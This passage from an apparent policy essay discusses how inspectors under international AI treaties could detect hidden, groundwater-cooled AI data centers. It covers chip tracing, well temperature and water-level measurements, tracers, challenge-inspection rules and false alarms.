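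Chip records would be useful however the hall was cooled. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for about 100 halls with 10,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Records of past sales may therefore be too incomplete to rule out a hidden hall, even if an agreement tracks every new chip.

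The people who work on a hidden data center may be the hardest trace to control. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's experience would suggest nearly five a day in a hall with 10,000 chips. Software can deal with some of them, but the hall would still need technicians on site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat infrared images and inspections of suspected sites as supplementary, because these methods work poorly on well-hidden data centers. They have more confidence in whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect putting a data center underground to cost more and involve more people, any of whom might talk.

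Groundwater cooling adds drillers, pump suppliers and probably a hydrogeologist to that group. But these are common trades, and some of the workers might believe they were building an irrigation system. Their evidence would be most useful when combined with other evidence, such as a shipment of chips to the same address.

### What inspectors could measure in wells

An inspector can measure the temperature along a well by lowering a thermometer on a cable and stopping every metre or so. A 100 m well takes about two hours at one minute per reading. Below the depth that the seasons affect, undisturbed ground usually warms slowly and steadily with depth, by about 0.03 K per metre under Paris. A layer 5 K warmer than the ground above and below it would stand out.

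The profile can also suggest how long the heat has been there. Conduction blurs the upper and lower edges of the warm layer by 4 or 5 m after one year and about 10 m after five, so sharp edges suggest that the heat arrived recently. At a well some distance from the site, the heat arrives after the hall opens.

Not every well will give a reliable temperature profile. If a well is open to several layers, water can flow up or down inside it and smooth out the profile. A working pump may block the thermometer, and pumping mixes water from different depths. An inspector could still run the pump for a while and measure the temperature of the water that comes out, which might be enough to show that something was wrong.

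Water levels respond much faster than temperatures. Suppose the 10 MW hall warms its water by 30 K and has its production and injection wells 1 km apart in the hypothetical aquifer. The water level would rise by about 1.2 m at a neighbour's well 500 m beyond the injection wells, and by about 0.45 m at 2 km. In a confined aquifer these changes take about a day to appear, while the thermal front takes 3.7 years to travel 500 m. In an unconfined aquifer the levels take months or longer to settle.

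A single reading of the water level would be weak evidence, since rain, irrigation and town wells can raise or lower it by metres. A rise on one side of a building and a fall on the other would be more distinctive. Inspectors with access to the pumps could ask the operator to change the flow briefly and check whether the water level in nearby wells changed. A change would show that the site was connected to the aquifer, but not that it contained computers.

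Tracers also show where water goes, but in most aquifers they take a long time to arrive. In this example, water from the injection wells would take about a year and a half to reach a neighbour 500 m away. The tracer at Nesjavellir travelled much faster only because the lava there is so permeable. If the agreement allowed it, an inspector could add a tracer on a first visit and ask local officials or residents to collect samples later.

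Heat is simple to measure inside the building. An inspector can clamp an ultrasonic meter to the outside of a groundwater pipe to measure the flow, read the water temperature on both sides of the heat exchanger, and calculate the heat with the power formula. For a 10 MW hall, a 5% error in the flow reading would shift the result by about 0.5 MW. The inspector could then compare the result with the electricity supply and ask to see the equipment producing the heat.

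### What treaty proposals would let inspectors do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A 10 MW hall would hold more than 600 times that many. The draft would let countries use satellites and other intelligence to check on each other, and forbid deliberate concealment that interferes with this. It isn't clear whether groundwater cooling would count as concealment, because an operator could say it saves electricity and water.

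The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes something similar. Both follow the example of the chemical weapons treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the rules would be:

- A country can request an inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities.
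- The agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, has to approve the visit by consensus.
- The inspected country must then grant access within 24 hours. During that time, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
- The country that made the request and the one being inspected both approve the inspectors.
- Each country receives at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

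The consensus rule is a serious weakness here because, as drafted, it seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites, which are the ones the other would most want to see. An inspected country could also reject particular inspectors, perhaps including the few with experience in groundwater.

The 24-hour deadline suits groundwater evidence. An operator can switch off computers within minutes, but the heat in the ground will still be there the next day, and probably for years. But water levels may start to recover within hours of the pumps stopping, so inspectors would want a recorder in a nearby well before they announced the visit.

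The draft does not mention wells or groundwater. It allows thermal measurements at declared data centers, but a challenge inspection of a suspected site might be limited to the site itself, even if the best evidence is under neighbouring land. A technical annex could give inspectors the right to measure existing wells and springs nearby, and to see drilling records and past readings. A country might accept this more readily than a search of a military building, because a temperature profile reveals little about other activities at the site.

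A verifier could also start by asking a question instead of inspecting. The draft's dispute rules require a country to acknowledge another country's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the concern was a warm spring beside a military base, a convincing answer might include the permit for a heating plant or temperature records showing that the spring was warm before the base existed.

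The draft's whistleblower protections explicitly cover contractors, suppliers and public officials, so a driller or a groundwater regulator would qualify. They would prohibit retaliation, allow anonymous reports and require countries to offer asylum. For checks on another country, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for clusters of every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but satellites as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more.

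Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear sites for hidden rooms and piping. At a declared data center, inspectors could similarly compare the pipes leaving the building with the plans. This would make it harder to hide extra computing beside a lawful data hall.

### False alarms

Most warm groundwater is unrelated to AI. The heat may come from a city's buildings and cooling systems, a factory, a landfill, a flooded mine or a natural spring. Water levels and power use also have many innocent explanations.

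This problem is worse when covert halls are rare. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 large electricity users above suitable aquifers, and one of them is a covert hall. If 5% of the ordinary sites have warm groundwater that nobody can immediately explain, there would be about 50 false alarms and one real case. At 20 inspections a year, visiting them all would take two and a half years, even if they were all in one country with no other suspected sites.

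Checking power use as well would shorten the list. If only one in ten of the falsely suspected sites draws steady power day and night, about five remain, along with the covert hall. But the number could be much higher, because the two signs may tend to occur together at ordinary sites. For example, a cold store that uses groundwater for cooling draws fairly steady power and also warms the aquifer.

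Evidence from unrelated sources, such as chip shipments and staff reports, is better because it has little to do with why ordinary groundwater warms. Verifiers could also ask the owners of the remaining sites for voluntary access. A food company would probably be willing to show an inspector its refrigerators, and a voluntary visit would not use up one of the year's 20 challenge inspections.
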